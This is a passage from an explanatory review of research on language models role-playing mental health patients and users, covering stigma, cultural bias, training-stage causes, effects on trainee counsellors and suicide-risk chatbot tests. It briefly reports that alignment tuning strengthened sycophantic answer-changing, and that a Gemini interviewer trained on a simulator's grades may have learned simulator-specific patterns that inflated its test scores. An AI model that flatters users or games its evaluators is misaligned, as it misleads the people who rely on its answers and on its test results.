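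A simpler explanation for MentalRoBERTa's preference for mental illnesses is that it was trained on forums about depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, so it may predict a mental illness after "who has" in any sentence. It also favoured mental illnesses in sentences about sympathy and offering help, which fits this explanation. Testing it on a neutral sentence, such as "I sat next to a man who has ___", would show how much of the preference is unrelated to stigma.

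The ratings of the text are also rough, because the software could not separate remarks about an illness from remarks about a person who has it. One of the Spanish sentences describes a 74-year-old woman who was very anxious after a dog bit her. Mina and colleagues interpreted the text after seeing the results of only two models, so they could probably have explained many different outcomes.

### The same question in Chinese and English

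Changing the language of the prompt is another way to look for the influence of training text. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B the same stigma questionnaires in English and Chinese, without asking them to play a patient. Higher scores mean more stigma.

| Questionnaire (range of answers) | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
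|---|---|---|---|---|
| What most people think of former patients (1–7) | 3.65 | 3.85 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Own attitude to mental illness (1–7) | 4.39 | 4.44 | 4.38 | 4.53 |
| Reactions to people in vignettes (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.92 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| What most people think of depression (1–6) | 2.21 | 2.73 | 3.00 | 3.14 |
| Own attitude to depression (1–6) | 1.33 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 2.44 |
| Shame about seeing a therapist (1–5) | 2.33 | 2.86 | 2.20 | 2.41 |
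| Attitudes of a health professional (1–5) | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.56 |

Thirteen of the 14 comparisons show more stigma in Chinese, and the other shows no difference. The smallest differences are weak evidence because each model answered every item 100 times with its randomness turned off. The repetitions are therefore close to copies, and the published significance tests overstate the evidence. When the researchers turned the randomness up, GPT-4o no longer showed a difference between languages in its own attitude to mental illness.

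The direction of the bias is consistent with research cited in the study that finds more stigma towards mental illness in East Asian societies, where people associate it with shame and loss of face. If Chinese writing reflects those attitudes, a model prompted in Chinese may be more likely to express them.

Two of the questionnaires are about what most people think, so a model that gives a harsher answer in Chinese may be describing Chinese public opinion correctly. Such an answer would show internalised stigma only in the weakest sense. But knowledge of public opinion can't fully explain the difference between languages, because the models also expressed harsher attitudes of their own to depression in Chinese.

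The differences may also have causes unrelated to Chinese attitudes. Ten of the 13 bring the average closer to the middle of its scale, so a general tendency to choose moderate answers in Chinese could produce much of the pattern. Giving the models a questionnaire on an unrelated subject in both languages would test this. The translated wording may also be slightly harsher, although the team checked its questionnaire translations by translating them back.

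Instruction tuning may differ between languages too. If most of the examples and ratings that teach a model to be tactful are in English, its answers in Chinese will be less tactful even if the web text in both languages is equally prejudiced. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) offers some evidence that later training matters. It used *OLMoTrace* (2025), which finds passages that a model's answer shares with its training text, to trace an open model's answers to moral questions in six languages. Most matches came from the first phase of training, but answers in languages other than English drew more on the later phases.

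### Depression in six countries

In a test closer to role-play, Sakai and colleagues told models to answer as an American, Canadian, Australian, Japanese, Chinese or Indian person with depression and to choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14. Clinicians have long reported that East Asian patients mention bodily symptoms, such as tiredness, more often than Western patients. In one study, 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients presented with bodily symptoms, compared with 13% of white Australians.

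In English, the models mostly failed to reproduce this difference, matching the clinical pattern in only three of 30 combinations of model, prompt and number of symptoms. Using the local language for the Asian personas brought the answers closer to that pattern in 15 of the 30, as many as one would expect by chance. A small DeepSeek model improved in every setting, while GPT-4o got worse in all of them.

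Nationality made little difference because the models nearly always chose the same symptoms. Across the English prompts, tiredness, low mood and loss of interest were by far the most common, and prompts that said only "a person with depression", with no nationality, produced almost the same list. Sakai and colleagues think this order probably reflects how often each symptom appears in training text, but they did not count those appearances.

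Models almost never chose suicidal thoughts as a symptom in English. The team suggests that safety training may suppress the subject. But simulated patients report suicidal thoughts too often on the PHQ-9, which is evidence that the subject isn't suppressed in general. A model that can name only a few symptoms may just pick the most typical ones, while it can report them all on the PHQ-9.

Four of the five models behind these results were small, and all are now old. Still, the results show that a cultural pattern can be well documented in the clinical literature without appearing in role-play.

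### Explanations that don't require stigma

Stigma in the training text is one of several possible causes, and they predict different faults.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma in the training text | Patients who are dangerous, incompetent or to blame, more often than patients with a physical illness | No such patients before instruction tuning |
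| The severity word in the prompt | Symptoms that are too severe or too uniform | The same symptoms without the word |
| Instruction tuning that narrows answers | Near-identical answers from any persona, ill or healthy | Equally uniform answers before tuning |
| Safety training that favours positivity | Gratitude, insight and quick recovery in all characters | The same optimism before that training |
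| Textbook descriptions | Every well-known symptom, few unexpected ones and no hostility | Frequent unexpected symptoms |

The severity word in the prompt explains little, because even without it, the models' most likely answers in *The Average Patient* tended to match the level typical of the condition.

Instruction tuning may narrow the range of answers a model gives, which would better explain why the questionnaire answers are uniform. This remains a plausible guess because the paper leaves the role of instruction tuning to future research.

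A push towards positivity would explain the sanitised posts, since they were almost as cheerful when the character had no disability, but it can't explain why simulated patients report so many symptoms.

Textbook descriptions of mental illness can explain the bias. A diagnostic manual or a leaflet lists all the symptoms of depression together, although few patients have every one. A model that learned mainly from such lists would give the patients it plays all the listed symptoms and leave out symptoms not on the list, such as fainting or hoarding. This roughly matches the questionnaire results. The bias would then come from accurate, well-meant training text, so removing prejudiced writing from the training data would not correct it.

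Several of these causes probably operate at once. If a simulated patient has every symptom in the diagnostic manual but talks about them like a counsellor, the symptoms could come from textbooks in the training data and the way of talking from safety training.

### Testing a model before and after tuning

Most companies release only the finished model. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes versions of its OLMo models from each stage of training: the first phase, fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and final training on tasks with checkable results. Researchers could have every version play the same patients and see at which stage each fault appears. The untuned version doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they would need a prompt format that works for all four, such as the opening lines of an interview transcript.

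No published study seems to have done this for mental illness. Related studies of other biases disagree about which stage matters:

- *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tuned different pretrained models on each other's instruction data and measured their cognitive biases. The results grouped by pretrained model more than by instruction data, which points to the first phase.
- *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that age bias in hiring decisions became significantly worse during fine-tuning on example answers and hardly changed afterwards.
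- *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* found that untuned models almost never changed their answers because of a misleading cue in the question. Tuning made the internal signal behind this behaviour three to five times stronger.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that tuning made OLMo 3 more likely to assume a worker was a woman but left the untuned model's stereotypes about particular occupations in place. The odds that it would assume a woman were 2.31 times those of the untuned model after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times at the end of training. If the same happened with mental illness, tuning could make every simulated patient more pleasant while leaving those with schizophrenia more threatening than those with depression.

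*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) provides the closest evidence on positivity. In one version of OLMo 3.1, a preference for harmless options stayed flat until preference training, then rose sharply. A related model, OLMo 3 Think, went through the same stages without developing this preference. The first model's preference data ranked chat replies, while the second's ranked the quality of reasoning, so the rise seems to depend on what the examples reward. Testing the same two models could show whether they also start to portray depressed characters as cheerful during preference training.

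These comparisons show at what stage of training a change occurred, but not which text caused it. A bias that exists before tuning could come from hostile news reports or from textbooks.

### Counting and changing the text

Researchers can try to separate those sources by counting associations in open training text. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) counted how often words for race and gender appeared within 100 words of a disease, then compared the counts with real prevalence and with the patients GPT-4 invented. Words for Hispanic people appeared near mentions of tuberculosis much less often than either the real figures or GPT-4's output would suggest. So GPT-4's patients did not simply follow the counts, although the text was at best a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published.

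A similar study of mental illness could count how often violence appears near "schizophrenia", "depression" and "diabetes" in the training data, then check whether the same ranking appears in role-play. Simple counts would include articles that deny any link with violence, so people would have to read a sample. OLMoTrace could help find relevant text, since it searches all 3.2 billion documents used to train an open model. But even if a simulated patient used the same words as a leaflet, this wouldn't prove that the leaflet caused the answer.

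The strongest test is to change the training text and train the model again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this with two sizes of OLMo 2 in *Rewriting History*. In documents that mentioned occupations for which the model showed gender bias, they changed "he" to "she" or the reverse, then repeated a short stretch of training. They tested the models by asking whom a pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." Bias fell in both models, for both male-dominated and female-dominated occupations.

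A second experiment shows that words appearing together are only part of the cause. When Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents that contained both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", the models learned fewer facts. But their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Deleting every crime report that mentions schizophrenia might likewise leave much of the association with violence in place. The team changed only short stretches of early training, so the effect on a finished model could differ.

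*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on different collections of text. Those trained on a medical collection prescribed opioids too often to some ethnic groups and too rarely to elderly people. Models trained on general web text showed a different pattern. The paper describes such differences as often unpredictable. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) makes the broader criticism that researchers can measure a bias after training but can't yet say which changes to the data would produce a given behaviour.

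The SSR training by Lan and colleagues is the closest thing to a retraining experiment for mental illness. It shows that new examples can affect when a simulated patient expresses shame, but it doesn't show where the untrained models' self-blame came from.

Researchers could test this directly by replacing "schizophrenia" with the name of a physical illness wherever it appears near mentions of violence in the training text, repeating the training, and tuning the original and altered models in the same way. If the altered model portrayed patients with schizophrenia as less threatening, and its portrayal of patients with depression didn't change, the replaced text would be a cause of the bias. Outside researchers could run this test only on open models, because the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish their training text.

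## What happens to the people and systems that rely on simulated patients

A biased simulated patient could mislead the students who practise on it, or let a faulty therapy chatbot pass its safety tests. Separate studies have measured how practice changes trainees' skills and how talking to a chatbot that acts depressed changes people's attitudes. Researchers have also given simulated and human users the same task and got quite different results.

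### What trainees learn from practice

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study of 94 novice counsellors in the United States and Britain. In a single 75-minute session, each participant chatted by text with three patients played by GPT-4o: a man who felt lonely after a holiday, a veteran in court-ordered therapy who wanted to see his children again, and a young adult with low mood whose parents favoured a sibling. Experienced counsellors and a doctoral student in clinical psychology wrote the cases.

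The first and third conversations tested participants before and after practice. In between, everyone talked to the veteran for 20 minutes. One group only practised, while the other could also read a second model's comments on each message and suggestions for better wording. Software then estimated the share of each participant's messages that showed a given skill. The table shows the change between the two tests in percentage points, with an asterisk marking changes that were not statistically significant.

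| Type of message | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4* |
| Good questions | +2.4* | +6.6 |
| Good reflections of what the patient said | +1.4* | +3.7 |
| Suggestions that needed improvement | −5.9 | −5.5* |

Trainees who practised without feedback became less empathetic. Louie and colleagues think this is because of how the simulated patients reacted. The patients were prompted to resist advice, so trainees gave bad advice less often. But the patients responded the same way whether or not trainees showed empathy, so trainees without feedback stopped showing it. The third patient also talked less about feelings, which may have led trainees to ask questions instead of empathizing. This could explain part of the decline, but not the difference between trainees with and without feedback, since both groups met the same patients in the same order.

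The benefit of feedback is less certain than the table suggests. The feedback model and the scoring software were trained on the same collection of annotated conversations, so trainees who followed the model's suggestions may partly have learned to do what the software scores highly.

If trainees adapt to a simulated patient's reactions, an unrealistic patient could teach them bad habits. The patients in *PSI-Bench* began to recover at about the third turn whatever their profile, so a student who practised on them might conclude that almost anything a counsellor says will help. A simulated patient with schizophrenia who became hostile at every question about voices might teach the student to avoid the subject. These are only possibilities, because Louie and colleagues did not measure stigma or how the trainees treated real patients.

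Trainees may not notice such faults. At least 88 of the 94 rated each patient as authentic. But one participant who had experience with substance use objected that the patient refused every suggestion, and said most real people would by then have pretended to agree to end the conversation.

Trainees were also poor judges of their own progress. Those who practised without feedback became more confident in their listening and questioning, although their empathy had declined. On average, their confidence in these skills ranked about 12 percentile points below their performance before practice and about 6 points above it afterwards.

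This makes the earlier Patient-Ψ study harder to interpret, because its evidence on training consists of opinions. On a scale from −2 to 2, the 13 trainees rated Patient-Ψ's benefit over the simpler GPT-4 patient at 1.1, and its benefit over usual methods such as textbooks and role-play with classmates at 1.6. The 20 clinicians expected slightly more benefit, at 1.4 and 1.7. Wang and colleagues didn't measure stigma either, and recommended randomised trials to test whether skills improve.

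### When the simulated patient does not match the answer key

All 20 clinicians in the Patient-Ψ study wanted trainees to see the original case after the session. However, the case is useful for checking a trainee's assessment only if the model portrayed the patient as the prompt described, and simulated patients tend to exaggerate.

Bossio Botero, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, measured the mismatch in a system for training people who rate depression in drug trials. Five experienced clinicians each interviewed the same four patients, all played by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a spoken voice, and scored them on the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, which runs from 0 to 60. The persona prompts specified totals between 14 and 39. The clinicians' totals were generally higher and differed from the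 specified ones by an average of 5.8 points, enough to move a patient into another severity category.

The clinicians largely agreed with one another, so careless scoring is an unlikely explanation. The model may have described the symptoms too vividly, or the clinicians may have rounded up, and Bossio Botero and colleagues can't tell which. If the model exaggerated the symptoms, a trainee who rated the performance correctly would appear to be overrating it. After enough corrections, the trainee might start to underrate real patients' symptoms.

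Asking the clinicians whether the patients matched their profiles would not have revealed the problem. After each of the 20 interviews, they agreed that the patient's behaviour matched the specified profile, even though they had just seen how far their own scores differed from it. Seeing the specified scores may have influenced their judgement.

### Two weeks with a depressed chatbot

Talking to a simulated patient might also make people less prejudiced. Psychologists have long found that prejudice tends to fall when members of different groups meet as equals and work towards a shared goal. In *From Interaction to Attitude*, Song, Jamieson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could stand in for a member of the other group.

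The chatbot played Holly, a university student with depression, but told participants at the start that it was not human. Every other day for two weeks, Holly told a short story about her illness. In one, she was waiting tables and could manage only one table at a time, down from five or six. One group of students then read material about mental illness. A second group worked with Holly to summarise the same material, taking turns to write and correct, and a third did the same with material about sleep. On the days in between, Holly asked questions about the previous story, such as whether the participant would want her as a teammate.

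Of the 84 students recruited, 78 took part in enough sessions to be included. Their wish to keep their distance from someone like Holly, measured on a scale from 0 to 21, fell from about 11.5 to between 8.5 and 9 in all three groups. They also became less afraid of such a person and less inclined to avoid them or see them as dangerous.

The decline is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the students' attitudes to people with depression improved. The study had no group without a chatbot, so taking the survey twice could account for some of the decline. The first survey followed a description of a person with a mental illness, while the second asked about Holly, whom the students had known for two weeks, so they may just have come to like her. Holly had also spent those weeks asking them questions much like those in the survey, and few people would tell a friendly, depressed student that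 they didn't want her on their team.

On a nine-point scale, support for making Holly accept treatment fell from 4.1 to 3.3 among those who read about mental illness and from 5.2 to 4.4 among those who summarised the same material with Holly. It rose from 4.2 to 4.7 among those who summarised material about sleep. Song and colleagues treat the rise as an unintended effect, but the significant result they report is for the groups' overall levels, so the rise may be due to chance.

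In interviews, some participants said Holly's behaviour was inconsistent. In her stories she struggled and lacked confidence, but in the joint task she summarised texts competently and gave useful corrections. Some who studied sleep with her thought she acted like a teacher and found this odd for someone with a mental illness. The inconsistency is partly a flaw in the design, because a language model wrote the summaries and did not tire or lose concentration. But many people with depression do their jobs well, so the participants may also have relied on a stereotype. If so, making simulated patients less stereotyped could make them seem less realistic to the people who use them.

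Holly is a poor guide to what an ordinary simulated patient would do, because the researchers scripted her stories and used GPT-3.5 mainly to respond to participants, with instructions to be friendly. They also checked the conversations and found no stigmatising content. A model that improvised the patient's whole account of the illness could have a different effect.

None of these studies varied how stigmatising a simulated patient was and then measured trainees' attitudes to real patients. Louie and colleagues measured skills but not attitudes. Song and colleagues measured attitudes, but all three groups heard the same stories. We therefore do not know whether practising on a stigmatising simulation makes students more prejudiced, or whether experience with real patients would soon correct the impression it leaves.

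### Simulated users in place of real ones

The evidence is better on what happens when simulated people take part in software tests. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems such as gallstones or a severe headache. Each participant imagined having the problem, decided what kind of care to seek and named the conditions that might be causing it. Some could consult one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine.

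The researchers then replaced the people with GPT-4o. They told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge and to consult the same chatbots about the same ten problems. They added this comparison after registering the plan for the main study.

| Result | People using a chatbot | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right kind of care | Under 44.2% | 57.3% |
| Named a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | 60.7% |

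The simulated users did better and varied much less. The researchers repeated each of the 30 combinations of problem and chatbot ten times. In 26 combinations, the simulated users chose the right care either every time or never.

Simulated users were also a poor guide to which problems people would find difficult. For choosing care, the slope of the line relating people's results to the simulated users' results was between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the chatbot. With a slope of 0.33, people would do only about 33 percentage points better on a problem the simulated users always got right than on one they always got wrong. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of results.

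People may have done worse because they didn't tell the chatbot enough. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers examined closely, the person's first message left out important information, and in only seven of those 16 did the person add more symptoms later. One person withheld details on purpose to test the chatbot. The participants were healthy and, like GPT-4o, were acting out a description, so pain or panic can't explain their worse results. People who are really ill might do even worse.

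None of the problems was psychiatric, and the models date from 2024. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) offers newer evidence from psychiatry. The researchers trained a Gemini model to conduct a first psychiatric interview by having it practise on simulated patients and rewarding it for interviews that another model graded highly. They then tested it before and after training on 60 cases, once with simulated patients and once with psychiatrists playing the patients.

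The training also helped when psychiatrists played the patients. Other psychiatrists, who did not know which version they were judging, scored the trained one higher in 46 of the 60 cases. But tests with simulated patients overstated the improvement. On an automatically scored scale from 0 to 1, the trained model gained 0.34 with simulated patients and 0.21 with psychiatrists. Its improvement on a case with a simulated patient was at most weakly related to its improvement on the same case with a psychiatrist (correlation 0.14, indistinguishable from zero).

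The simulated patients were probably easier to interview. The trained model took a median of 16 turns with them, compared with 60 with the psychiatrists. It had also been trained on the same simulator, so it may have learned patterns specific to that simulator.

Simulated patients can therefore show that one version of a chatbot is much better than another, but they are less reliable for measuring how good a chatbot is or identifying which patients it will fail. The psychiatrists were also acting, so the comparison does not show how either version would do with real patients.

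### Testing chatbots on suicidal users

If the mix of simulated users is unrealistic, a test can rank the worse chatbot higher. The table illustrates this with invented figures for two chatbots that have to recognise suicidal users. Some of these users say openly that they want to die, while others only hint at it.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises users who say it openly | 95% | 85% |
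| Recognises users who only hint | 40% | 70% |
| Overall, if 90% say it openly | 89.5% | 83.5% |
| Overall, if 50% say it openly | 67.5% | 77.5% |

If nine in ten simulated users are open about it but only half of real users are, the test will favour Chatbot A, even though Chatbot B would recognise more of the real users at risk.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how chatbots respond to simulated users who may be at risk of suicide. According to the paper, OpenAI has reported that 1.2 million people a week express a suicidal plan or intent to ChatGPT. Clinicians helped create the test's 100 personas, of which 30 have a high risk of suicide, 30 medium, 30 low and 10 none. A language model plays each persona in two conversations with the chatbot. Another model then judges the transcripts by answering up to 35 questions, such as whether the chatbot noticed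 the risk, asked about it and directed the user to human help.

The first simulated users were too polite. They wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team changed the instructions to have them match their language to the persona and leave if the conversation was not helping. Many then left in apparent frustration.

Belli and colleagues warn that the simulated users might reinforce harmful stereotypes, especially when a persona belongs to several minority groups. They therefore left race out of the personas and names out of the prompts. This removes an obvious trigger for stereotypes, but the test then can't show whether a chatbot responds worse to users of a particular race.

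The team assigned most other features, such as money worries and social isolation, at random and independently of one another. This stops the designers from making every high-risk user poor and lonely, but it also removes links between these features that exist among real people, as random changes to questionnaire answers did in *The Average Patient*. GPT-5.2 then wrote parts of the biographies, which could reintroduce stereotypes, although clinicians checked the final list.

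The scoring could also miss one form of prejudice, which is treating an unhappy but safe user as suicidal. When the judge finds no sign of risk in a conversation, it marks the questions as irrelevant and stops, so a chatbot would apparently lose no points for doing this.

Clinicians have rated how realistic VERA-MH's conversations are, but Belli and colleagues advise against relying on those ratings, because clinicians know how people talk in therapy and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. They call for a separate study of realism, which would first require deciding what to compare the conversations with. Until then, a good score on VERA-MH shows only that a chatbot responded well to these simulated users. A bad score is easier to act on, because a dangerous reply to a plausible message is a fault even if few real users would write that message.

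Real users may also be ashamed to say what is wrong. Schmidgall and colleagues worked with a panel of clinicians to list 21 safety risks, including patients who hide something because of stigma, and used the list to write 256 difficult simulated patients. The trained model failed to recommend urgent care often enough in 12.9% of these cases, typically when the patient hid a crisis behind ordinary physical complaints.

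### Judgements by people with lived experience

None of these studies asked people who have had a mental illness to judge the portrayals, though they could say whether a simulated patient resembles anything they have been through. VERA-MH's developers invited comments on their plans for 60 days from several groups, including people with lived experience, but the paper does not report what they objected to. Louie and colleagues acknowledge that their cases reflect how professionals and peer supporters describe patients' problems, and that patients might describe them differently. They suggest letting people with lived experience contribute their own stories.

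Clinicians are not a full substitute for patients, because each clinician knows only certain patients. In the Patient-Ψ study, one clinician wanted the simulated patients to name their emotions more often. Another, who worked with people from prisons, thought this was unrealistic because those patients rarely named their feelings. Clinicians also miss whatever patients decide not to tell them. For example, the warehouse worker who told his manager he had a bad back may have told his doctor the same.
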